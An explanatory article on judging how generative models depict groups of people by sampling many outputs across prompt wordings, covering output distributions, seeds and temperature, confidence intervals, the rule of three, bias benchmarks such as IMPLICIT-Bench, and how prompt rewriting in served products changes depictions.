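# Judging how a generative model represents a group by comparing many outputs across prompt wordings

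## What does it mean to evaluate a model by the range of its outputs?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. The same prompt usually gives a different result each time, so a single picture of "a farmer" doesn't show how an image model depicts farmers in general. Researchers who want to know how a model portrays a group of people or a place therefore collect many outputs, record what each one shows, and study the collection.

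Take a small invented case. An evaluator requests ten pictures for each of three prompts and notes a few things about every picture.

| Pictures (out of ten) showing | "a farmer" | "a farmer in India" | "a farmer near Mumbai" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 9 | 10 | 7 |
| a woman | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| a figure from behind, gender unclear | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a tractor or other machine | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| an ox or buffalo | 0 | 8 | 4 |
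| a turban | 0 | 9 | 5 |

Ten pictures per prompt are too few to estimate anything closely, but they are enough to explain with.

### From a prompt to a distribution

A text model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's developer page *Advanced usage* gives an average of about four characters per English token. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Suppose a story has reached "The farmer wiped", and the model gives "his" a probability of 0.80, "her" 0.15 and "their" 0.05. That one draw settles the farmer's gender, and later pronouns will mostly match it.

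Many image models work by diffusion. They start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the prompt, until a picture is left. Different starting noise leads to a different picture. Some image generators work more like text models. OpenAI (2025) described its older DALL·E as a diffusion model and the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it predicts each part of the picture from the parts before it. In both kinds of model, chance affects which picture a prompt produces.

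What a prompt fixes, then, is a set of probabilities. The usual notation is

p(output | prompt, settings),

read as "the probability of this output, given this prompt and these settings". For a text of *n* tokens it is the product of the *n* probabilities of the individual draws, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens already written. All the outputs a system could give to one prompt, each with its probability, make up the *output distribution*. Nobody can list it in full, because the number of possible texts or pictures is far too large. An evaluator sees only draws from it, and the column of counts for "a farmer in India" is a rough estimate of a few of its features.

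In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) base their whole evaluation on the distribution of characters a model invents over repeated generations. They treat each character as a draw that depends on a place, a role and the generation setting. An invented character has no true gender or religion for the model to get wrong, so they don't count any single character as an error.

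The *seed* is the number that starts the random draw. Computers produce "random" numbers with a formula that gives the same series whenever it starts from the same seed. An example in the documentation of Cohere, a language model developer, shows a model asked twice for a random word with the seed 45, and it outputs "onomatopoeia" both times. Hosted services don't always repeat outputs this reliably. OpenAI promises only "(mostly) deterministic" outputs, and Microsoft cautions that responses can still vary when the seed and the recorded system configuration both match. Seeds help other people rerun an evaluation, and they let an evaluator give two image prompts the same starting noise, so less of the difference between the two images is due to chance. However, using one seed for everything would hide the variation under study.

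*Temperature* controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. At *T* = 0.5 the farmer's "her" falls from 15% to about 3%, and "his" rises to 96%. At *T* = 2, "her" rises to about 26%. A count of women farmers would therefore differ greatly across the three settings, even with the same model and prompt, so any reported share describes a model at a particular temperature. Outside evaluators cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list it among the settings that can make a request to Claude Haiku 5.5 fail.

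### Two sources of variation

Two pictures of farmers may differ because the evaluator ran the same prompt again or because the evaluator changed the wording. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. The researchers wanted to know how much the answers to a single input varied and, when they revised a prompt, whether the change they saw in the outputs was meaningful or just noise.

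For a yes-or-no trait, the variance within prompts and the variance between them add up exactly to the total. Machines appear in 9 of the 30 farmer pictures, a share of 0.3, so the total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The three prompts have shares of 0.7, 0 and 0.2, which give variances of 0.21, 0 and 0.16, with an average of 0.123. The remaining 0.087 is the variance of the three shares around 0.3. So about 59% of the variation comes from generating repeatedly from the same prompt, and 41% from differences between prompts. Some of that 41% is due to chance, because ten pictures give only a rough estimate of a prompt's share.

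Evaluators also need to distinguish two kinds of change to a prompt such as "a farmer in India". A *paraphrase* is a rewording meant to leave the request unchanged, such as "one farmer in India". A *group swap* changes only the words that name the group or place, as in "a farmer in France". An evaluator who wants to learn how the model represents India is interested in the effect of the swap, but needs paraphrases to see how much the outputs change with wording alone. If "one farmer in India" produced three tractors and "a farmer in India" produced none, a gap of three tractors between India and France would be very weak evidence about how the model represents either country.

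Changing the task in a prompt can shift the measured rate of stereotypes much more than changing the random seed. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) tested one small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with prompts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They used four prompt families, each built around one task: describing a job applicant, continuing a story, listing the points of a workplace incident, or writing a staff memo. With five paraphrases of each prompt, two levels of randomness and five seeds, this produced 3,200 texts. For each condition, they took the group with the highest rate of stereotype keywords. That rate ranged from 9.4% to 12.5% when only the seeds changed, but from 4% for memos to 23% for stories across the prompt families, so an auditor who flags anything above 5% would pass the model on memos and fail it on stories.

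The contrast is striking, but it overstates the effect of wording alone, because a memo and a story are different tasks and a story has more room for colourful description of any kind. A keyword list is also a crude measure of stereotyping. Raising the temperature increased the stereotype rate too, though by a smaller amount. A higher temperature makes uncommon words more likely, which helps the minority pronoun in the farmer example but also favours stereotype keywords here, since they were uncommon in these texts.

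### What "representing a group" covers

An evaluator can check a set of outputs for four things: which traits appear, how often they appear, how varied the outputs are, and who or what is missing. In the invented set of ten pictures of Indian farmers, nine show turbans and eight show draught animals. The pictures vary little, since most show nearly the same scene. None of them include women or machines.

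Absence is hard to measure because no single picture shows it. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* that an evaluator can't establish erasure without naming a better alternative to the output and saying what knowledge the output should reflect. They define erasure as the de-emphasis of a target relative to an alternative that does less to reproduce an undesirable social or historical pattern. For instance, a summary doesn't erase anyone's nationality if the original document never mentioned it. Their definition is for text, but it also applies to the pictures of farmers. The target is women who farm, the pattern is treating farming as men's work, the knowledge is what farming in India is like, and the alternative is a set of ten pictures that includes some women. Someone who rejects the complaint can then say which of these parts they disagree with.

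These features matter because of *representational harm*. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from an earlier definition by Su Lin Blodgett, on which a system does this harm when it shows some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them, or fails to recognise that they exist. It differs from allocational harm, which is the unfair distribution of things like loans and jobs. Corvi and colleagues then define three forms:

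- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as like one another and unlike other people, and treats the shared trait as a sign of who truly belongs.
- Demeaning portrayal lowers a group by marking it as different, without making the trait a test of belonging.
- Erasure presents a social hierarchy as simpler than it is, as in the claim that bisexuality is not real.

*Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) defines stereotypes as negative generalisations, while Corvi and colleagues also count flattering or neutral ones. Ten dignified, sunlit portraits of turbaned farmers would pass under the narrower definition but could fail under the wider one.

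Much of this harm comes from a set of outputs rather than any single one. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes *instance harm*, which one output does by itself, from *distributional harm*, which exists only in the aggregate. The sentence "he was a doctor" is harmless by itself, but a model may do harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context leaves the matter open. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes the dialogue agent Sparrow, notes that the agent could obey its rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when users ask about notable scientists. The same paper cites earlier findings that measures against instance harms, such as toxic language, can make distributional harms worse, which evaluators would miss if they checked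 outputs one at a time.

Some harms, however, come from a single output. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, cite the case of a system that labels a photograph of a person of a particular race as an animal. A rate of one in ten thousand would not excuse such a label. Averages hide cases like this, which is a reason to examine individual outputs as well as totals.

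### The steps of an evaluation

Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, found no official standard for evaluations of this kind. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) does set out a procedure for studying gender in television plots. The researcher repeatedly asks the model for a synopsis of a sitcom about a young professional in New York, and has human coders or another language model score how each synopsis represents men and women. The researcher treats the average score for the prompt as the model's default, and compares it with a chosen standard and with the result for the same request set in Madrid. An evaluation has six steps when each choice is spelled out.

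1. Choose the question. "Does the model show Indian farmers as poorer than French ones?" and "Does it show them as more alike?" need different labels and different arithmetic.
2. Choose the prompts, including the paraphrases and the group swaps.
3. Choose the draws: how many per prompt, with which seeds and at what temperature. Vladimirova and colleagues add a decision that is easy to forget, which is what to do when a system refuses the request. Dropping refusals can conceal that the system refuses more often for some groups.
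4. Label what comes back. Some outputs will not fit any category, like the farmer seen from behind. Zheng and colleagues report the share of outputs they could label separately from the mix among those outputs. Near Mumbai that gives nine pictures in ten, and women in two of those nine.
5. Choose the measure, which might be a simple share, a gap between two prompts, or an index of how diverse the outputs are.
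6. Choose the standard that the result has to meet. Vladimirova and colleagues want evaluators to justify any pass mark or to register it in advance, since a threshold picked afterwards can produce either verdict.

The last step, comparing the outputs with a standard, is the most open to dispute. Zheng and colleagues asked six leading language models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77% and 100% of each model's characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of actual American chief executives and 49.8% of the resident population, and an equal split would be 50%. The models exceed all three figures, but by very different margins. A model that made exactly half its executives women would match an equal split but exceed the share among actual chief executives by 17 percentage points. Engelmann and Susser doubt that matching any real population is the right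 test, because a group's boundaries are often contested and an accurate picture can still help keep people in a low position. They would have evaluators ask whether a depiction lets the people in it take part in society as equals, which can't be judged against a census percentage.

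## Why does one output mislead, and how many are enough?

Claims about how a model depicts farmers are nearly always about how often it depicts them a certain way. One picture of a farmer on a tractor shows that the model can produce such a picture, but not how often it does.

Suppose model A puts a tractor in 70% of its farmer pictures and model B in 30%, and an evaluator has one picture from one of them without knowing which. If the evaluator starts out thinking A and B are equally likely, a tractor in the picture makes the odds 7 to 3 in favor of A, so naming A will be wrong three times in ten. Ten pictures from the same model are much better evidence. Each picture with a tractor multiplies the odds for A by 7/3, and each picture without one multiplies them by 3/7. If seven of the ten have tractors, the three without cancel three of the seven, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to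 1, in favor of A.

More often the evaluator knows which model is which and wants to compare them. Even for two models this different, comparing one picture from each gives the right answer only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), when A's has a tractor and B's doesn't. In 42% of comparisons, both pictures have a tractor or neither does, so the models look the same. In the other 9%, only B's has one, which wrongly suggests that B produces tractors more often.

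A single output also does little to distinguish a common result from a nearly universal one. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give the example of two prompts, one whose outputs pass a test 60% of the time and one whose outputs pass 99% of the time. Both will probably pass on a single try, and a pass is only about 1.65 times as likely with the second prompt as with the first.

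### What people conclude from one output

People often conclude too much from one output. Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can’t Prompt*, studied how people without AI expertise write prompts. According to Reif and colleagues' summary, some users stopped revising as soon as they saw the behaviour they wanted once, and others gave up a promising prompt after one failure. Both habits can lead users to misjudge a prompt. A prompt that works 30% of the time has a 66% chance of working at least once in three tries, while one that works 90% of the time still fails on its first try one time in ten.

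There is little evidence that showing people more outputs keeps them from being misled by a single one. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) studied 19 people at a university, most of them doctoral or master's students. Each participant got one question, such as who invented the lightbulb or a logic puzzle about siblings, and read a single GPT-4 answer, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar passages marked in colour. About half saw the single answer first and the rest saw it last. After each condition, they rated their workload, their trust in the system and how human it seemed.

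The number of answers had no statistically significant effect on any of these ratings, but with 19 people, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reif and colleagues cite the study as showing that a single response leads to undue trust, which is more than the ratings support.

The interviews afterwards were more suggestive. One participant with the logic puzzle said of a single answer, "I'm more inclined to trust it because I don't know any better", but lost that trust after seeing ten conflicting answers. By contrast, a participant who kept getting the same main answer about the densities of Jupiter and Saturn said they wouldn't even check Google. But repetition only shows what GPT-4 usually answers, which may be wrong. Similarly, nine turbans in ten pictures of Indian farmers are good evidence of how the model depicts these farmers, but no evidence of what they actually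 wear.

### How close a sample comes

If a model shows a trait in a share *p* of its outputs, the share in a sample of *n* independent outputs will scatter around *p* with a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

About 95% of samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. If the true share is one half, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten outputs, 9 with thirty and 5 with a hundred. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs, so halving it takes four times as many.

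In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026), a language model rated one image 5,000 times. When the mean rating was computed on random subsets of growing size, its error shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of runs. The study settled on 50 runs per image because the error falls little beyond that. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of how often a prompt leads to a failure settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples. *FailureAtlas* (2025), which maps what image models fail to draw, used 25 images per concept because success rates changed little after about 15.

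A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because any running share settles down as each new output counts for less than the one before. The twenty-sixth output can't move the share by more than 4 points, however wrong the share is. If the true share is one half, the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way with 25 outputs and 14 with 50. Samples of this size are fine for a study that averages over thousands of concepts, but they leave a good deal of doubt about any one concept.

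An evaluator has to estimate the true share from the sample. The simplest method puts the observed share into the formula above, then adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors. This method is unreliable when the observed share is near 0% or 100%. Suppose 29 of 30 invented characters are women, or 96.7%. The standard error is 3.3 points, so the interval runs from 90% to 103%. If all 30 were women, the standard error would be zero, which wrongly implies that 30 outputs are enough to know the true share exactly.

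The *Wilson interval* avoids this by working out the standard error from each candidate for the true share, and keeping every candidate *p* that the observed share p̂ doesn't contradict:

|p̂ − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Solving for *p*, with *z* = 1.96, gives the two ends:

[p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 29 out of 30, the interval is 83% to 99%. The lower end is about 83% because, if the true share were 83.3%, the standard error would be 6.8 points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives 13.3 points, about the gap between 83.3% and the observed 96.7%.

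Zheng and colleagues had six models invent 30 chief executives each, and the same formula gives intervals for their results. The model with the fewest women produced 23 out of 30 (77%), with an interval of 59% to 88%. The model with the most produced 30 out of 30, with an interval of 89% to 100%. Thirty draws were therefore enough to conclude that each model makes more than half of its American chief executives women, but not enough to rank models with similar scores. Ten draws give a much wider interval. Seven men in the ten pictures of "a farmer near Mumbai" are compatible with any true share from 40% to 89%.

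An evaluator planning a study can reverse the calculation to find how many outputs it needs. For a margin of *m* either way and a true share of *p*, the number is about 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*². It is largest when the true share is one half, where a margin of 10 points takes about 97 outputs and a margin of 5 points about 385. At a true share of 90%, the same margins take about 35 and 139.

Comparing two prompts takes more pictures than measuring one, because both samples contribute error. With 30 pictures for each prompt and true shares near one half, the margin of error on the difference is 25 points. So an evaluator who finds tractors in 60% of the French farmer pictures and 40% of the Indian ones has not yet established a difference.

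All of these figures assume independent draws, such as ten stories from ten separate requests. If the model writes all ten in one reply, they aren't independent, because each story depends on the ones before it.

Repeating a prompt with a different seed shows how much the output varies when the wording stays the same. In *Same Layout, Different Count* (2026), researchers asked the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for set numbers of objects. Up to about ten objects, changing the number in the prompt moved the count in the picture about twice as far as changing the seed did. Past ten, changing the number moved the count about as far as changing the seed, and not towards the number requested. For requests between 12 and 30, the number in the prompt explained about 1% or less of the variance in the counts. Someone who compared one picture for "12" with one for "30" would probably find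 different counts and could easily attribute the difference, wrongly, to the wording.

### Groups that never appear

A count of zero is the easiest result to over-interpret. If a group's true share of a model's outputs is *p*, the chance that *n* outputs all leave it out is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The *rule of three* comes from setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p*. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A group that appears in none of 30 outputs could therefore still have a true share near 10%.

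The ten pictures of "a farmer in India" included no women. The rule gives a ceiling of 30% for the share of women, but it runs slightly high for small samples, and the exact calculation gives 26%. A model that shows a woman in a quarter of such pictures could still produce ten without one by chance, so ten pictures can't establish that the model leaves women out.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) uses a related rule: with *n* samples, any rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero. For each mathematics problem that models seldom solved, the researchers sampled at least 16,384 answers, then continued until they had ten correct answers or had reached 32,768 in total. Evaluators could do the same for rare groups, sampling until the group has appeared ten times or they reach a set limit, so that the rarest groups get the most samples.

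Small samples usually underestimate how often rare events happen, and occasionally overestimate it by a lot. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses to each prompt and concluded that samples of three or fewer systematically underestimate the risk of failure. Estimates from samples of any size are right on average, but most small samples contain no rare failures at all. If a response has a 2% chance of failing, about 94% of evaluators who draw three responses would see no failures, and the other 6% would estimate a failure rate of 33% or more. The same would happen with a group that appears in 2% of a model's stories.

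| Claim about one prompt | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| The model can produce the trait | 1 that shows it |
| The trait's share, within 10 points | 97 |
| The trait's share, within 5 points | 385 |
| The gap between two prompts, within 10 points | 193 for each |
| The group's share is below 10% | 29, with the group in none |
| The group's share is below 1% | 299, with the group in none |

The rows for shares and gaps assume true shares of one half, and everything below the first row uses the 95% standard.

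### IMPLICIT-Bench and its three seeds

Few studies of representation generate hundreds of outputs per prompt. For *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated three per prompt and measured how much chance affected the results. Their benchmark tests what image models depict when a prompt leaves a detail open, and whether the models follow a prompt that asks for the opposite of the stereotype.

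The study began with StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two older collections of human-written sentence pairs in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. A language model turned each pair into three prompts for the same scene, one neutral, one specifying a man and one specifying a woman. A neutral prompt might be "A mover helping with relocation". The image model Qwen-Image rendered every prompt with three seeds, and two models that can interpret images scored each result from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype.

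From these scores Dai and colleagues computed a lean,

|*s*ₙ − *s*ₐ| − |*s*ₙ − *s*ₛ|,

where *s*ₙ, *s*ₐ and *s*ₛ are the scores of the neutral, anti-stereotype and stereotype pictures. If these are 4, 1 and 5, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, and the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. They kept the 1,831 scenes, out of 4,705, whose average lean over the three seeds was positive under at least one of the two scorers.

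In the retained scenes, 52% of the neutral pictures showed the stereotype and 5% showed its opposite. A second labeller, GPT-5.4, chose "neither" more often, which lowered the figures to 37% and 3.5%, but the ratio was still about ten to one. Requests for the stereotype succeeded 72% of the time, and requests for its opposite 48%. The gap was widest in scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype. There, 97% of requests for the stereotype succeeded, compared with 54% of requests for the opposite, and 31% of requests for the opposite produced the stereotype instead. Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to choose the scenes, had an even wider gap of 59 points in the group of scenes where its own stereotype was strongest.

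The researchers also tried to weaken the defaults by having a language model rewrite the neutral prompts. When the model was given the stereotype that the scene evoked, a combined score for low bias and faithfulness to the prompt rose by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. When it had to infer the stereotype, the score fell slightly.

The 52% rate comes from scenes that the researchers picked because Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype in them, so it can't be generalized to all prompts. It is probably somewhat high even for these scenes. When Dai and colleagues generated new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes with three fresh seeds, the average lean fell from 1.73 to 1.20, and the share of scenes with a positive lean fell from 87% to 61%. Among rejected scenes, the average rose from −2.54 to −1.61. When evaluators select scenes by a noisy score, they partly select for favourable noise,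 which fresh seeds don't reproduce. Evaluators who search for biased prompts should therefore measure the bias on different seeds from those used in the search. The gap in following requests persisted on the new seeds, at 46 points in the group with the strongest defaults.

The leans from two single seeds correlated at 0.62, and Dai and colleagues put the reliability of a three-seed mean at 0.83. The second number follows from the first. Treat the lean measured with one seed as the scene's own lean plus noise from the seed. Two seeds have the first part in common and not the second, so their correlation equals the fraction of the variance that comes from real differences between scenes. If the total variance is 1, then 0.62 of it comes from the scenes and 0.38 from the seeds. Averaging three seeds leaves the 0.62 alone and cuts the noise to 0.38/3 = 0.127. The scenes now account for 0.62/(0.62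 + 0.127) = 0.83 of what remains. In general form this is the *Spearman–Brown formula*,

*r*ₖ = *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the correlation between single seeds and *k* is the number of seeds. Five seeds would give 0.89, and it would take twelve to reach 0.95.

A reliability of 0.83 means that two separate sets of three seeds should put the scenes in similar orders, but three pictures are still too few for a good estimate of how often one scene comes out stereotyped. Dai and colleagues report that for "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture they sampled. With only three pictures, the true share of women could still be as high as 63%. The finding about requests in general is far more secure than the finding about movers because it rests on thousands of pictures.

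### Why an average needs fewer seeds than a single prompt

Dai and colleagues recommend at least three seeds, although their totals hardly depended on the seed. When they recomputed the share of neutral pictures that leaned towards the stereotype separately for each seed, the three results differed by at most 5.9 points under any scorer. Individual scenes changed from seed to seed, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

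With *M* prompts and *k* outputs for each, the standard error that chance in generation adds to the overall average is inversely proportional to the square root of the total number of outputs, *M* × *k*. For a trait with a true share of one half, a single output has a standard error of 50 percentage points, while the average of single outputs from 1,831 prompts has one of 1.2 points. An estimate for the mover prompt alone would need 1,831 pictures of movers to be as precise, because outputs from the other prompts don't reduce its error.

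Results from other benchmarks fit this. On *WISE* (2025), which tests whether image models can apply knowledge of the world, Qwen-Image averaged 0.503 over five seeds with a standard deviation of 0.005, and only models with close scores changed places. Rankings are less stable when the total number of images is small. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, noted that many papers of the time had people judge fewer than 100 pictures per model. In their own experiment with four models, a stable ranking took more than 500. To estimate an average, it usually helps more to sample new prompts than to resample old ones, because new prompts also reduce the error from an unrepresentative prompt set.

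An accurate average can hide large differences between questions. Kher and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on 80 questions, with a judge choosing the better answer each time. The first model won on 41 questions in one run and about half the time across repeated runs, so the two looked interchangeable. But the repeated runs also showed that the first model won more than three quarters of the time on 23 of the questions, and the second did so on about 20 others. A study of gender could miss similar differences between occupations. A model whose characters are half women overall might make nearly all its nurses women and nearly all its engineers men, and one story per occupation wouldn't reliably show which occupations were skewed.

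In another of their tests, an AI agent failed four of fifteen simulated household tasks on a single run. Over fifteen further attempts, it completed two of those four tasks at least ten times. Different settings may explain part of the mismatch, since the model always chose the most likely token in the single run but not in the repeated runs.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often one output gets the same verdict (refusal, partial help or full help) as many outputs together. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, running each request twenty times per model (five seeds at each of four temperatures). Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the twenty runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the twenty-run verdict 92.5% of the time.

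That figure is high for a single draw because of the kind of trait Larsen was measuring. More than half of the requests to that model got the same verdict in all twenty runs, so one draw was enough for those. The model was far less consistent on requests involving copyright, where the most common verdict covered only 57% of responses on average. The gender or dress of an invented person will often vary about as much, so evaluators shouldn't expect single draws to work as well for representation as they did for refusals.

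Some prompts produce much more consistent outputs than others, so drawing the same number from each prompt wastes some outputs. Kher and colleagues propose a sequential method. After each output, they update the range of plausible rates for that prompt, then draw the next output from the prompt where it should most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen rate. On the 80 questions, this took less than half as many outputs as equal allocation. It took no fewer on a set of harmful requests where the model nearly always refused and the chosen rate was 95%.

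Their method also lets an evaluator stop whenever the answer is clear enough. The Wilson interval assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of draws beforehand, so anyone who keeps drawing until the share looks right and then reports that interval will overstate the certainty of the result.

### When one output is enough

One output is enough if the claim is only that a model can do something it should never do, such as label a person as an animal. Showing that such a fault is rare requires many more. By the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 outputs without a single case to conclude that the rate is below one in 10,000.

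Even then, repeated draws help distinguish a rare lapse from a persistent fault, and the two need different repairs. Kher and colleagues repeatedly sampled a model's answers to 100 harmful requests and estimated a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A single run would have recorded one failure for that request, just as it would for a rare lapse on a request the model nearly always refuses.

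One output is also enough when the response is nearly fixed. Reif and colleagues show a set of outputs from a prompt for a made-up historical figure in which most of the characters are named "Elara", so one output would probably show the usual name. But it is hard to know beforehand that a response is nearly fixed. After ten identical outputs in a row, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the model gives that response at least 74% of the time. It takes 59 in a row to raise that figure to 95%.

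At temperature 0, a model is much more likely to give nearly the same response each time. Larsen found that one response matched the overall verdict 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, and he recommends using a single sample only at temperature 0.

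## Is the evaluator sampling the model or the product around it?

The evaluator is usually sampling the product. When someone types "a farmer" into a chat app, hidden instructions, prompt rewriting and filters may be applied before or after the image model runs, and each can change the pictures that come back. The model and these other parts together make up the *served system*. An evaluator who wants to know what users see should sample the served system as it is. To learn what the model itself does, the evaluator has to bypass the other parts or measure their effect.

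### From the typed prompt to the output

The software places the company's instructions, known as the *system prompt*, ahead of the user's words, where the user doesn't see them. If the app keeps a memory of earlier chats, it may add details from those, so a request for a farmer may produce different results for a new user and for someone who has spent a week asking about Punjab. A language model may then rewrite the request. The image or text model generates an output with sampling settings the company has chosen, and filters can block the request beforehand or the output afterwards. The company can change any of these parts without announcing it.

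Programmers can avoid some of this by using an *API*, a channel through which one program sends requests to another. Most evaluations use APIs, and the results don't always carry over to the chat product. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent questions from nine benchmarks, including one on social bias, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both channels. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average. Answers also varied slightly more in the chat products, where two runs of the same question agreed less often, by 2.1 points. Adding publicly circulated copies of the system prompts to the API requests, or changing the temperature and reasoning settings, shifted some results but didn't reliably close the gap.

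Most questions in those benchmarks have right answers, so the figures don't show how much a depiction of a group would change. The companies also don't disclose which model version runs in a chat window, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

### Prompt rewriting

Many image products expand a short prompt into a paragraph before generating an image, partly to add detail and variety. OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* describes tests of whether this step adds details of gender and race to the prompts that should have them.

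With rewriting, the output distribution is a mixture:

p(image | typed prompt) = Σ p(rewrite | typed prompt) × p(image | rewrite),

where the sum runs over all possible rewrites. Suppose a rewriter turns "a farmer" into a man 60% of the time and a woman 30% of the time, and leaves gender open in the other 10%. If the image model follows instructions and draws a man 70% of the time when gender is open, the product shows men in 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 67% of pictures. That is close to the model's own 70%, but about 90% of the variation in gender now comes from the rewriter. An evaluator who saved one rewritten prompt and reused it for every picture would probably see only men or only women.

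Sheng, Tuyttens and von Keyserlingk (2025), in *The erasure of intensive livestock farming in text-to-image generative AI*, measured how prompt rewriting affects pictures of farms. They wrote 24 prompts about dairy and pig farms, some naming a country, and sent each to DALL·E 3 both on its own and with OpenAI's suggested instruction for limiting rewriting, which is to add no detail and use the prompt as it stands. They generated 100 images for each of the 48 prompts, with a separate API call for every image, and kept the rewritten prompts to check whether the instruction had worked. GPT-4o sorted the images into outdoor, indoor and unclear, and one of the researchers reviewed them all and corrected 4.8%.

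For "A dairy farm." the rewriter added details such as lush grass and grazing cows, and every image showed cows on pasture. With rewriting suppressed, 60% showed cows indoors, feeding through metal barriers. So the image model produced a fairly even mix of scenes, which rewriting reduced to one. For "A pig farm." 99% of images showed the animals outdoors with rewriting, and 96% showed them indoors when it was suppressed. The pig images varied little in either case, but rewriting changed the usual setting from indoors to outdoors.

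Asking for realism hardly helped, as a prompt for an image that "accurately represents the reality" of most dairy farms still produced pasture scenes 94% of the time. With this wording, a request to leave the prompt unchanged did not prevent rewriting, but it made the rewrites simpler and lowered the figure to 77%.

The country prompts show how rewriting can hide the effect of a group swap. With rewriting on, between 90% and 100% of dairy images showed pasture, whichever country the prompt named. With it suppressed, the simplest prompt gave these results:

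| Country in the prompt | Images with pasture, rewriting suppressed | Actual access to pasture |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | under 3% of lactating cows |
| Germany | 6% | 50% in 2012, projected to reach 5% by 2025 |
| New Zealand | 29% | 99% |

An evaluator who tested only the ordinary product could have concluded that the model doesn't distinguish American dairy farming from New Zealand's. But suppressing the prompt rewriting didn't make every picture more accurate. New Zealand's cows do graze, and the pictures from rewritten prompts came much closer to showing that.

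The study excluded the 8.4% of images that fitted neither category. OpenAI has released several image models since DALL·E 3, so these percentages don't describe its current product.

Newer systems still rewrite prompts, though. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues collected rewrites from DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 for 280 everyday scenes, each set in up to 31 combinations of country and language. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of ten distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet", appeared in 77% to 96% of the rewrites, whatever the topic. When the prompt asked for an opposition politician in Australia, the rewrite added the Sydney Opera House and a koala.

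To find out whether the rewrites caused stereotyped pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original and rewritten English prompts to two open image models that have no rewriter. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the rewritten prompts, as were pubs and cobblestones for the United Kingdom. But for India, the image models supplied bindis, dhotis and curry without any rewriting, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The comparison used one rewriter and four countries. The main study used one image per prompt, so it shows repetition across topics better than the spread of outputs from one prompt. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (Liu, Janowicz and Karimi, 2026) examined that spread for a picture of Vienna and found that the rewritten prompts varied more than the pictures did.

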